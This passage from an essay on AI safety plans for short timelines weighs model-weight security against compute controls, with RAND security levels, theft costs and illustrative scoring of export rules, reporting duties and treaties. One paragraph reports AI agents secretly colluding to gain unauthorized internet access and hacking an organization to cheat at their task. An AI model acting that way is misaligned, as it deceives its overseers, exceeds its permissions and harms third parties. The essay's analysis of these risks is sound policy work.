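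Hobbhahn's plan deals less well with developers who refuse to take part. One commenter pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing any weights. That seemed to leave about nine weeks to stop anyone else from building an unsafe AI, and the commenter asked how Hobbhahn planned to do it. Even security good enough to prevent theft can't stop a competitor from making the same discoveries independently, and safety research helps only if the competitor uses it. Neither of the plan's two layers would stop a developer who didn't want to be safe, but a control on chips might.

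### A plan for governments

A commenter named Akash called Hobbhahn's assumption that governments wouldn't react in time plausible and reasonable, but said it excluded work that could make the US government more likely to get involved or to do something useful if it did. He suggested writing a second short-timeline plan on the opposite assumption, that technical tools would not be enough and that government action was the main hope.

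Much of his alternative is preparation. Researchers would demonstrate dangerous AI capabilities, choose the best people to explain the risks to senior officials, and have those people practice answering objections. Governments would get better at detecting and responding to sudden dangers. AI companies that had fallen far behind the leader would decide in advance whether to merge with it or to make a joint appeal for government action, at some sacrifice to themselves. Others would design a national or international AI project, in case governments became much more concerned, and develop ways to verify that developers were following domestic or international rules.

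Akash didn't mention chips, but verification would probably involve them. In a plan like his, persuading a government to act would come first, and compute controls would be something to have ready once it had decided to.

He gave several reasons to be uncertain about what the US government would do. A new administration was about to take office under an unusually unpredictable president. ChatGPT had increased the government's interest in AI more than many people expected. The September 11 attacks had led to the Patriot Act, and Congress had recently moved to ban TikTok. An AI system might also cause a real-world incident.

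Such incidents have now happened. *So where's this AI thing going* describes how, in May and June 2026, about a thousand AI agents secretly worked together to get unauthorized internet access and hacked another organization to cheat at their task. Other agents hacked parts of OpenAI itself. They did little damage. The United States tightened its chip rules that November in response to Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, so the change is not good evidence that the incidents made the government more willing to limit compute for safety.

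Another commenter thought that a sudden increase in government involvement would also make an AI safety treaty possible. With officials and the public alarmed, the commenter suggested, at least the United States and China might agree on one within a few weeks to a year. Governments can move quickly after a shock. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, but it was a domestic law, while an AI treaty needs a rival's consent and a way to check the rival's compliance. If the opportunity lasted only weeks, negotiators would have to use existing verification methods, which is a reason to work on verification beforehand.

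Hobbhahn answered, without defending the omission, that he would love to see someone set out the government-centered plan in more detail. He said that writing his own post had helped him decide what mattered most, and that a similar exercise might help with governance. His answer suggests that he had left this planning to someone else rather than judged the work less valuable than his own list.

A commenter who broadly liked the plan objected to Hobbhahn's claim that leaving out any part of the first layer would very likely lead to catastrophe. The commenter thought that a company that kept its models' reasoning readable and monitored it carefully would very likely ensure, even without a second line of defense, that the first AI to speed up alignment research was not scheming successfully. The commenter added that the world might even get through without the level of security Hobbhahn wanted,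 if only by luck. Hobbhahn accepted the criticism. He said a more accurate claim would be that such an omission clearly poses more risk than humanity should take, and that this threshold is far below certain catastrophe.

His concession weakens the case for excluding everything else. A planner could set other measures aside until the first layer was complete if every item in it were indispensable, but an item that only reduces the risk by some amount has to be compared with the alternatives. Another month spent on a backup safeguard might reduce risk less than a month spent on ways to verify a limit on training runs. Hobbhahn did not attempt this comparison, but he wrote that a better plan would state where the risk comes from and how much risk a developer is willing to take, and that even rough estimates of what each measure achieves would be informative.

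### Changing one premise at a time

Suppose AI that can replace a top researcher still arrives in 2027, but governments are willing to act. The first layer stays in the plan, because people still need to know whether the first AI researcher is scheming and to protect its weights. Governments can now help with security, as Hobbhahn hoped. They can also restrain other developers, so the plan has a place for measures to find, limit and verify large training runs. Some of these might take longer than two years to set up, so the early date would affect which compute controls are worth including, but it would not be a reason to leave them all out.

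Clymer's plan comes closest to a real example, since he published it in the same month and assumed a similar date. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, he judged that political will to coordinate was likely to be low, but he did not assume it would stay low. He preferred a coordinated pause of more than about four months to any other outcome, and said that Magma, the plan's hypothetical developer, should always choose one if it looks plausible. Before then, Magma might agree with other developers on what would trigger a slowdown and adopt ways to verify such agreements.

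Magma's top priorities are raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and preparing extreme security, and they do not include a compute cap or a chip registry. Clymer included a pause and verification in his plan because he was more open to coordination, but he did not include compute controls by name. He was still writing for a company, so his plan is a test of only part of the change.

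One commenter on Hobbhahn's post expected AI about as soon as Hobbhahn did, in two to three years, but proposed going further. The commenter's plan was to avoid building AI vastly more capable than people, use existing AI to speed up technical work on governance, and press governments and companies to enforce the limit. The plan is brief and does not say how they would enforce it, but a rule that binds every developer is central to it despite the short timeline.

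Suppose that governments remain unwilling to act but the date moves to 2035. Hobbhahn gave longer-term alignment research a low priority because working out the fundamentals first was too risky when time was short. With ten years available, that approach looks much less risky. A company could also complete security projects that take several years, and it would have time to build the safety culture he thought impossible by 2027, but it still could not cap anyone else's compute.

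| Measure | 2027, governments unwilling (Hobbhahn's case) | 2027, governments willing | 2035, governments unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning, monitoring and tests for scheming | First layer | First layer | First layer |
| Security | First layer, but incomplete | First layer, with more government help | First layer, and more complete |
| Longer-term alignment research | Second layer | Second layer | Probably first layer |
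| Safety culture | Second layer, probably out of reach | Second layer, probably out of reach | Second layer, within reach |
| Limits on other developers, including their compute | Absent | Included | Absent, except for existing export rules |

The last two columns are inferences from Hobbhahn's reasons, since he planned only for the first case. Moving the date changes the order of the measures that companies can carry out themselves. Limits on other developers appear only if governments are willing to impose them, so his assumption about governments is the main reason his plan omits compute controls.

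The date still has an indirect effect, because governments have more chances to change their minds in ten years than in two. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 10 percent chance each year of becoming willing to act. The chance that they do so at least once is 19 percent over two years and 65 percent over ten. Someone who expects AI in 2035 therefore has much less reason to assume that no major law or treaty will come first. An early date helps to justify that assumption, but a planner can accept the date and still reject the assumption, as Akash did.

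Hobbhahn also thought AI might improve itself through better software alone, which may have given him another reason to leave out compute controls, though he didn't make that connection. Several commenters argued that governments could do little to control progress driven by algorithms. If they are right, limits on chips might not be worth including even if a government were willing to impose them.

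### Later plans and lists

Other people soon began collecting plans and asking for better ones. *What AI safety plans are there?*, published in April 2025, lists eight. Three are documents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Others include the plans by Hobbhahn and Clymer, as well as Karnofsky's 2022 analysis, in which chip monitoring is a speculative idea. Most of the list consists of what companies or technical researchers might do, but compute controls are central to at least one entry, the one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. That entry links to an essay in *Time* magazine in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for a ceiling on the compute used in training. The list's author warned that the MIRI documents were not a complete plan.

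In July 2025, Peter Gebauer, a research manager in AI governance, proposed a prize competition in *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans*. He kept two of Hobbhahn's conditions, that AGI arrives within two to four years and that there are no major safety breakthroughs, but he did not ask entrants to assume that governments would stay out. Every entry would have to explain how to overcome the technical, social and political difficulties of building safe AI, and he wanted some entries to address government involvement explicitly.

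Compute governance is a small part of the work Gebauer recommended. His 11 examples of useful planning include Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes monitoring chips to verify that developers obey rules on large training runs. Four others are about international institutions for AI. The project's funding page, Manifund's *Contest for Better Short Timeline AGI Safety Plans*, lists Google's technical approach to safety and MIRI's research agenda on governance as starting points for entrants. Gebauer's choices fit the result of the substitution test, because he expected AI about as early as Hobbhahn did but allowed for government action. They are weaker evidence of how planners would have ranked compute. He had raised no money when he proposed the contest, and he does not appear to have announced any winners.

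*AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, published in March 2026, is more pessimistic about companies than Hobbhahn was. Its author, who says he is not a safety researcher, considers plans like Hobbhahn's reasonable but "almost certainly unrealistic." He does not believe that a company competing for customers and investors will devote its best models to safety research. He expected the pressure to increase once Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. When a reader complained that he never justified the figure of 12 months, he replied that it was a rough estimate based mainly on when the companies were likely to go public.

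He also wrote that every mechanism constraining AI companies "besides compute" was dead or expiring. The compute constraint he meant was a shortage: companies can't get as many chips as they want, and safety teams have to compete for the ones they have. He wanted to make safety profitable by writing it into business contracts, product certification and liability rules, and did not suggest that governments use the shortage to limit what companies build. In a footnote he mentioned seeking larger commitments of compute, which would not limit a company's total use. He had even less confidence in companies than Hobbhahn did, but he also expected little from governments, and he too left out compute controls.

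## Why security of model weights comes first

Most of the plans leave out limits on other developers' compute, but all of them ask AI companies to protect their models from theft. Karnofsky, Clymer and Hobbhahn all put security among their main measures, and Greenblatt ranked it higher. In a 2024 reply to Bowman's checklist, he wrote that having extreme security in place by the time AI substantially speeds up AI research was "the most important intervention on current margins in short timelines." He was judging the value of effort beyond what people were already doing, so other work might still matter more in total.

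### The five security levels

The usual terms for these demands come from *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research organization. The report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should withstand. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons.

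| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or not targeting the company in particular | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for any contact with the weights, and two independent layers of security |
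| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful | A completely isolated network for storing weights, and eight independent layers |

Attackers at the top level are far better equipped than those ordinary companies plan for. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) compare an attack at this level to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The draft is from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies and government.

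Experts agree much less about the upper security levels than about the lower ones. Some who spoke to RAND thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers. An author who demands SL5 is therefore setting a goal, and nobody is sure which measures would achieve it.

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn asked for SL4 or higher by the time AI can replace a top researcher. Bowman wanted the first human-level systems to be safe from "all but the most sophisticated nation-state-level attacks." He left protection against the most sophisticated attacks for the next stage, when human-level systems would already be doing much of the research.

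Greenblatt took Bowman's standard to be roughly SL4 and thought it too weak. He wanted SL5 as soon as AI makes the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive. Bowman had defined human-level AI as AI that could take over AI research, and Greenblatt guessed that such a system would speed up that research more than tenfold. If so, the strongest security in Bowman's plan would arrive after the period when thieves would most want the model.

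Greenblatt did not think SL5 would be enough for long. He expected that once AI sped up work on AI, weapons or hacking more than tenfold, states would mount attacks with more resources than any before. He suggested reaching SL5 first and going beyond it within a year, though he thought even this plan probably carried an unacceptable risk.

Bowman went no further because he thought his standard was about the most a company could manage without heavily interfering with its research and products. Greenblatt agreed that SL5 would be a large burden, especially if a company adopted it in a hurry. But he expected that by then governments would treat AI as a matter of national security and companies would be selling much less to the public.

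### The case for security first

Theft of the weights would do three kinds of damage. It would end the developer's lead, since the thief gets the result of the training without paying for it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival could erase years of disadvantage this way and that the race would intensify. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards by retraining it to accept requests it used to refuse. Finally, a company's decision to withhold a model it considers too dangerous to release protects nobody once someone else has a copy.

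A company can start improving its security without a government, and it has a commercial reason to do so. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Securing the weights protects that investment, whereas accepting a cap on compute means giving something up. With only two or three years to work in, an author looking for the best return on effort will naturally prefer a measure that companies already want.

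These are good reasons to put security near the top, but weaker reasons to leave compute controls out, because the damage from a theft depends on how many chips the thief has.

### What a thief needs besides the weights

According to RAND, someone who has stolen a model's weights needs only its architecture and enough compute to run it. The architecture, the structure the weights fit into, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them. RAND put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

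At that price, running one copy around the clock at 100 tokens per second costs at most $43 a day. A criminal group could easily afford that, so chip controls would do almost nothing to stop a thief who wants to run one copy of a model for hacking or for help with a biological weapon.

A rival that wants to automate AI research needs many more copies. At the same price and speed, the 10,000 automated researchers at the low end of Hobbhahn's forecast for 2028 would cost about $158 million a year, and the million at the high end would cost about $16 billion. Prices for future models may be very different, but running the copies would still require chips. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many copies of the same model, and would have fewer chips left for the experiments those copies designed and for training a successor. The theft would end the leader's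 advantage in software but not in hardware.

Renting chips abroad would weaken this limit, as it has weakened American export rules. But a thief would then have to load the stolen weights onto someone else's machines, which makes discovery more likely.

Export controls on chips also depend on the security of model weights. The controls work largely by making it hard for a rival to train a leading model, and a rival that steals one doesn't need to train it. If a government denies chips to a country but leaves the weights poorly guarded, that country can still steal the most expensive product of those chips.

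### Secrets that fit in a few sentences

Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, so a company can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. A two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to get out at one megabyte per second, and more than six years at 10 kilobytes per second. Anthropic put a lot of work into limits of this kind, which Karnofsky called a pretty good bet in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. However, some of RAND's experts thought such limits were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

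Algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a company train a better model with the same chips, have no such protection. A thousand-word description of a new method would pass through the slower of those two connections in less than a second. Bowman noted that a few sentences or paragraphs are often enough to describe such a method, and thought these secrets might be much harder to protect than weights. He was unsure how much they would matter before human-level AI, but recommended investing substantially in protecting them, "if only as practice." Greenblatt took this to mean that Anthropic was in effect assuming that capable attackers would eventually get its secrets, an assumption he found frightening but probably right for the time being.

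Two years after the first study, RAND researchers returned to the problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights. RAND calls this knowledge "far harder to contain" than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The main remedy it proposes is to divide the knowledge so that few people ever have a complete method. The report defines five levels of protection, matched to the same five kinds of attacker. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Researchers used to discussing ideas freely would have to stop, which could slow the company's own progress.

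Stolen weights are more useful than a stolen method to someone with few chips. Weights are ready to run, but a method only helps a developer train a model, which still takes a lot of compute and data. Chip controls therefore do more to limit the damage from leaked methods, which security protects worst, than from leaked weights. A planner who expects methods to leak whatever the company does has a reason to rank chip controls higher, though none of these authors makes this argument. The argument would fail if the leaked methods were so efficient that a small number of chips was enough.

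### When a rival advances by copying

Poor security also changes what a company loses by slowing down. The usual objection to a pause, or to a domestic cap on training runs, is that competitors will pull ahead. How far ahead they get depends on how much of their progress comes from stolen weights.

If the leader pauses for six months, a rival that started three months behind and does its own research as fast as the leader did before the pause will end up three months ahead. A rival that advances only by copying the leader will catch up and then have nothing left to copy. Most rivals would fall somewhere in between. For example, a rival that steals the leader's latest model at the start of the pause and does its own research at a quarter of the leader's earlier pace would be about six weeks ahead at the end.

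A company that expects its models to be stolen anyway gives up less by slowing down than it may think, since whoever steals them also benefits from each month it races ahead. This favors restraint but doesn't justify neglecting security, because a company with well-guarded weights keeps its lead and can use some of it to work on safety.

The argument also stops holding once the stolen model can do AI research by itself. The thief can then make progress without the leader, and how fast it progresses depends on how many copies of the model its chips can run. Greenblatt's demand for SL5 applies from about this point.

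### Whether security can arrive in time

Hobbhahn doubted that companies could reach SL5 in time. He also warned that some of the measures a company would need when it automates its research take years to develop, so work on them has to start well before they seem necessary. A RAND study had judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, the study's lead author, has since called for such help in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach that level.

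Thiergart and colleagues show why securing model weights takes so long. Under their draft standard, the machines that hold the weights of the most sensitive models would sit in a sealed-off part of an isolated network, with each group of machines inside a single building. Large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The chips themselves would need to protect the weights even from someone who had seized the surrounding computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully meet this requirement, and chip makers need years to add such features. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That target is at least a year after Hobbhahn's date for an AI that can replace a top researcher.

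Companies' security was weak at the start. *Security*, a talk FAR.AI published in May 2025, mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which falls short of SL2. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* described Anthropic, under its earlier policy, as the only company that said it wanted to protect its models from states, and judged that Anthropic was not on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4, even for AI that could fully automate AI research.

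By 2026, the leading companies were at roughly SL3, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic had adopted some measures of the kind SL4 requires, such as allowing only approved programs to run. OpenAI may have done the same but had published less about it. The article also lists lapses at Anthropic that spring. The company accidentally revealed information about its Mythos Preview model and exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April, an unauthorized group reached the model itself through access Anthropic had given an outside contractor. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but a company that can withstand insiders and criminals should not make such mistakes.

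Anthropic reports on its progress in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In May 2026 it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October 19 it had built a prototype of its main research work under extreme security and was measuring how much this would reduce productivity. It had not concentrated on physical security to match, and it had only begun to use the necessary controls regularly. It aims for a major hardening of its systems by July 1, 2027. In the same document, Anthropic says its AI could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027.

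Security at the level these authors want therefore fails the feasibility test that Hobbhahn applies to treaties and laws in his assumptions. He rightly kept it in his plan because even incomplete security is worth having, since SL3 keeps out criminals even if it doesn't keep out a determined state. But incomplete compute controls are worth having too, because an export rule that smugglers sometimes evade still leaves a rival with fewer chips. The advantage of not needing a government also applies mainly to the lower security levels, since Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government involvement.

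Karnofsky's view changed once he saw the work from inside Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he took some responsibility for having emphasized weight security. He still considered it extremely important, but no longer obviously the best part of security to prioritize. He worried that the attention to it had drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that would help against all sorts of attacks.

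If Karnofsky is right that a company could not protect its models from the most capable states in time without pausing or slowing drastically, the strongest security requires a slowdown, which has the same problem as any other slowdown by a single company. He thought it might be worthwhile if the rest of the industry were certain to do the same, but he did not consider that plausible. Limiting everyone's compute is one way a government could provide that certainty, so an author who demands SL5 by 2027 needs compute controls more than one who settles for SL3. Greenblatt came closest to connecting security with compute controls. In the reply that put security first, he also wanted to use large amounts of AI labor to buy time, partly through better satellite tracking of data centers and better ways to verify agreements. But he expected most of that work to happen once AI was powerful enough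 to do it, and he wanted SL5 in place by then.

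## Whether compute controls can arrive in time

Hobbhahn's assumption that no major treaty or law would arrive in time is partly about speed. Even a willing government might take so long to limit compute that dangerous AI would arrive first, so a planner with little time could leave compute controls out without taking a view on what governments want. But some controls are much faster than others. The United States can bring an export rule into force within days, while a treaty with inspections usually takes years.

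### How long each control takes

Implementation time runs from the decision to adopt a control until the control takes effect. It doesn't include the years advocates may spend persuading a government to adopt it.

Export rules are the fastest compute controls to introduce. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can issue an interim final rule, which binds exporters before the bureau has dealt with public comments. It issued one for its November 2026 restrictions on the remote use of chips.

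A president can impose a reporting duty nearly as quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on very large computing clusters and on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Legislation is slower but harder to undo. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and since August 2025 developers have had to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

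Chip location checks have no such precedent. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, set its first requirements to take effect 180 days after enactment. That would be enough time only if the checks are feasible, as Representative Foster says and the chip industry's trade association disputes.

Safeguards built into new chips take longer because engineers have to design, test and manufacture them. Thiergart and colleagues expect chip makers to need years to add the hardware features that SL5 calls for. A feature that limited how many chips could work together would probably take about as long. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia recently began shipping Rubin, its newest generation of chips. It is too late to add a safeguard to Rubin's design, so one that governments order now would have to wait for a successor.

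How long a treaty takes depends heavily on whether it requires inspections. The 1963 treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water entered into force less than three months after the final round of talks began. It had no inspections because each government could detect such tests with its own instruments. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took 22 months from the decision to negotiate until it entered into force, even though the two countries had already been inspecting each other's weapons for two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after it opened for signature, not counting the negotiations.

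A treaty on AI could resemble any of these, depending on what it limited. An agreement to stop building large data centers might be quick to negotiate, because it could be verified partly by satellite. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the biggest sites with satellite images and permits, and finds that they go from empty land to operation in under two years. Satellite images don't show what a data center is computing, so they couldn't be used to verify a cap on training runs.

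The estimates below are rough judgments based on these cases.

| Control | Implementation time | In force by the end of 2027, if adopted in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Export rule | Days to a few months | Yes |
| Reporting duty | 3 months by executive order, about a year by legislation | Yes |
| Chip location checks | 6 to 18 months | Probably, for newly sold chips |
| Safeguards in new chips | 2 to 4 years until the first sale | No |
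| Treaty with inspections | 2 to 5 years | Almost certainly not |

### Weighing speed against strength

The controls that arrive soonest are mostly the weakest, so a planner has to decide how much strength to give up for speed. A simple way to compare two controls is to multiply three numbers for each: the chance that governments adopt it, the chance that it is in force before the dangerous system arrives, and the amount it would then reduce the risk of catastrophe. The second number adds a deadline to the earlier comparison between a worldwide agreement on chips and a new way of testing models.

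All the inputs are illustrative. Suppose governments have a 50 percent chance of adopting a reporting duty for large data centers, which would cut the risk by 4 percent. They have a 15 percent chance of adopting a treaty that caps training runs and lets inspectors check them, which would cut the risk by 40 percent. In the last column, the date has a 40 percent chance of being the end of 2027, a 30 percent chance of being the end of 2029, and a 30 percent chance of being the end of 2032.

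| | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | Spread of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty: chance of being in force in time | 90% | 100% | 100% | |
| Reporting duty: score | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Treaty: chance of being in force in time | 2% | 30% | 80% | |
| Treaty: score | 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The scores are expected cuts in risk, in percent. The reporting duty scores about 15 times as high as the treaty if the dangerous system arrives in 2027, but less than half as high if it arrives in 2032. The treaty scores higher once its chance of being in force in time reaches about one in three, which with these inputs happens shortly after 2029.

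The treaty is narrowly ahead under the spread of dates, even though 70 percent of the probability falls on years in which it would lose, because its advantage in 2032 makes up for its near uselessness in 2027. If we raise the probability of 2027 and divide the rest equally between the other two dates, the reporting duty takes the lead once 2027 reaches about 44 percent.

These results depend heavily on the chance of adoption. If governments have a 5 percent chance of adopting the treaty, its score for 2032 falls to 1.6 and the reporting duty scores highest at every date. An author who doubts that governments will adopt a treaty will therefore rank it low even if there is plenty of time.

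The score also treats the two controls as alternatives, which they often aren't. Inspectors enforcing a cap need to know where the chips are, and a reporting duty gives them a first count. A control that arrives a month late also scores zero, although it might still restrain later systems if limits on chips still slow AI that improves itself.

### New chips and the chips already sold

A safeguard built into chips also comes into force gradually. It covers almost none of the world's chips on the first day, and its coverage grows as buyers add new ones, so it depends on how fast the world's stock is growing.

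If the stock of installed compute doubles every *d* months, then *t* months ago it was 2^(−*t*/*d*) of its present size. Ignoring retired chips, the share of today's stock made in the last *t* months is therefore 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*).

The latest figure for *d* comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. That figure covers the chips sold each quarter, but the formula needs the doubling time of the whole stock. If sales keep doubling every nine months, the stock's doubling time will approach nine months too. So far the stock has grown somewhat faster. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, which means it doubled in about 7.6 months. This is partly because sales grew about sixfold in 2023, before slowing to about 2.5-fold a year.

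| Time since all new chips began to include the safeguard | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 7.6 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 60% | 67% | 37% |
| 24 months | 84% | 89% | 60% |
| 36 months | 94% | 96% | 75% |

At the current pace, a safeguard would cover most of the world's AI compute within a year of becoming standard on new chips, even if no one modified the chips already sold. In an industry with slower growth, regulators might have to wait a decade for old equipment to wear out. The largest training runs also tend to use the newest chips, so coverage of those runs might rise faster than the figures in the table.

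The time protected chips need to make up most of total compute runs from when the last unprotected chips leave the factory, which may be long after the first protected ones do. Older data on Nvidia's chips show how large the difference can be. Total compute from those chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, and Epoch AI found that at that rate older generations fall below half of the cumulative total about four years after their introduction. Growth at that rate doubles the total in about ten months, so older chips should fall below half only ten months after buyers switch entirely to newer ones. Nvidia was still selling the older generation for much of the four years.

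Export rules benefit from the same growth. If a country received no new chips while everyone else's stock doubled every nine months, its compute relative to theirs would fall to 40 percent of its starting level in one year. The rules don't affect the chips the country already has, but those chips quickly become a small share of the world's total.

Unprotected chips can be dangerous even as a small share of the stock. If the stock doubles every nine months, they would make up only 16 percent of it after two years, but that 16 percent would be the entire stock of today. Developers trained every model that existed in late 2026 on some part of today's stock, and the leading AI companies use less than half of it. Better algorithms would also let a developer do more with these chips each year. If a dangerous system needs only about as much compute as today's largest training runs, someone could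 build it entirely on unprotected chips. Governments would have to find the old chips, register them and perhaps buy some back.

The calculation shows a conflict between two compute controls, chip safeguards and a freeze on chip production. The ideal pause Karnofsky described in 2023 included such a freeze. It would keep the total number of chips down, but it would also stop protected chips from displacing unprotected ones. A government that wanted both controls would do better to introduce the safeguard first and the freeze later, if it had time.

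With two to four years until the first sale, the safeguard would cover none of the stock at the end of 2027. It would cover between 0 and 60 percent by the end of 2029, and between 84 and 98 percent by the end of 2032.

### Which dates to plan for

The score so far treats a given cut in risk as equally valuable whenever it comes. Some people argue that planners should give an early arrival of advanced AI more weight than its probability alone justifies, because their work would make more difference in that case. Fewer people are preparing for it, and the risk that AI takes over is higher when the world has had less time to get ready. If that risk is twice as high in 2027 as in later years, a control that removes a tenth of it does twice as much good in 2027.

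Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) disputes this. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a particular time. A planner should multiply leverage by the probability that AI arrives then. The note compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

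It accepts both arguments for an early date but also gives arguments for a later one. With more time, people concerned about AI can raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. A later arrival probably means slower progress afterward, which gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI systems that people can still control.

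Forethought also asks how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. Preventing one is worth more if the world then avoids other disasters, such as a coup that leaves a handful of people in charge. Two of its researchers separately estimated the chances of avoiding such disasters. One estimated that a future without a takeover would be 29 percent more valuable if AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other estimated 54 percent. They put the value for 2045 below that for 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. They warned that they could easily have ranked the dates differently if they had made the estimates on another day, so the figures illustrate the method better than they support a particular date.

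If we add these considerations to the score, two planners who agree on every date and probability can still rank the controls differently. Starting from the spread of dates, if we double the weight on 2027, the reporting duty leads the treaty by 2.6 to 2.1. If we instead increase the weight on 2032 by 40 percent, which is roughly the middle of Forethought's estimates for 2035, the treaty leads by 2.6 to 2.2. With both changes, the duty leads slightly, by 2.9 to 2.7.

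Forethought's advice on reducing the risk of takeover also depends on who it is for. It thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field can probably do the most good by planning for an early arrival, while funders should concentrate on dates closer to 2035 because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. By this reasoning, a lawyer who can draft an export rule should plan for 2027, and a foundation that could fund several years of work on chip security should plan for later. Hobbhahn and Bowman were both in the first group, which may help explain why neither spent much time on slow measures.

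Forethought did not discuss compute controls in particular, but it noted in its scenarios that the United States currently controls the supply chain for AI hardware, and that China is more likely to make advanced chips at home the longer AI takes. On a 2035 timeline, a control that relies on the US position may therefore have more time to arrive but less effect. However, Forethought also expects a later rapid increase in AI capabilities to depend more on chip production, which would make chips a better place to intervene.

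A planner can also choose measures that would be useful across many possible arrival dates for AI. People often treat the median of a forecast as a deadline. Someone whose median is 2028 may drop a project that would do the most good in 2030 for a worse one that finishes sooner, even though by their own estimate AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving after the median. Moving a median by two years may also change the probability for any particular year by only a few percentage points, too little to justify a new plan.

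The reporting duty is robust in this sense, since its score hardly changes between 2027 and 2032. So is research into how inspectors could check the use of chips without learning trade secrets, because a treaty would need it whenever governments negotiate one. An organization can still reasonably prepare for just one scenario if others are preparing for the rest, but a funder or a government has less justification for doing so. As Forethought points out, planners can't always put off preparing for later dates without consequences, and a safeguard that needs four years is one example.

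### Hobbhahn's forecast and the record so far

How much weight 2027 deserves is partly an empirical question, and there is now almost two years of evidence since Hobbhahn made his forecast. In *What's the short timeline plan?* he expected AI systems to do the following:

| Year | Hobbhahn's median forecast in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Machine-learning engineering tasks of about 30 minutes, fairly reliably |
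| 2025 | Tasks of two to four hours, and sometimes research good enough for a conference workshop |
| 2026 | Eight-hour tasks, and sometimes research good enough for a top conference |
| 2027 | The work of a top researcher at an AI company |
| 2028 | Automation of approximately every knowledge-based job |
| 2029 | More than 95 percent of the tasks that had economic value in 2024, including physical ones |
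| 2030 | Billions of superhuman systems throughout society, including politics and the military |

He based this on a decade of faster progress than most people had expected, the companies' forecasts, and his belief that existing methods faced no fundamental obstacle. He thought the 2027 milestone might come as early as the end of 2025, but it did not come by then.

The closest measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models were reaching up to 27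 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

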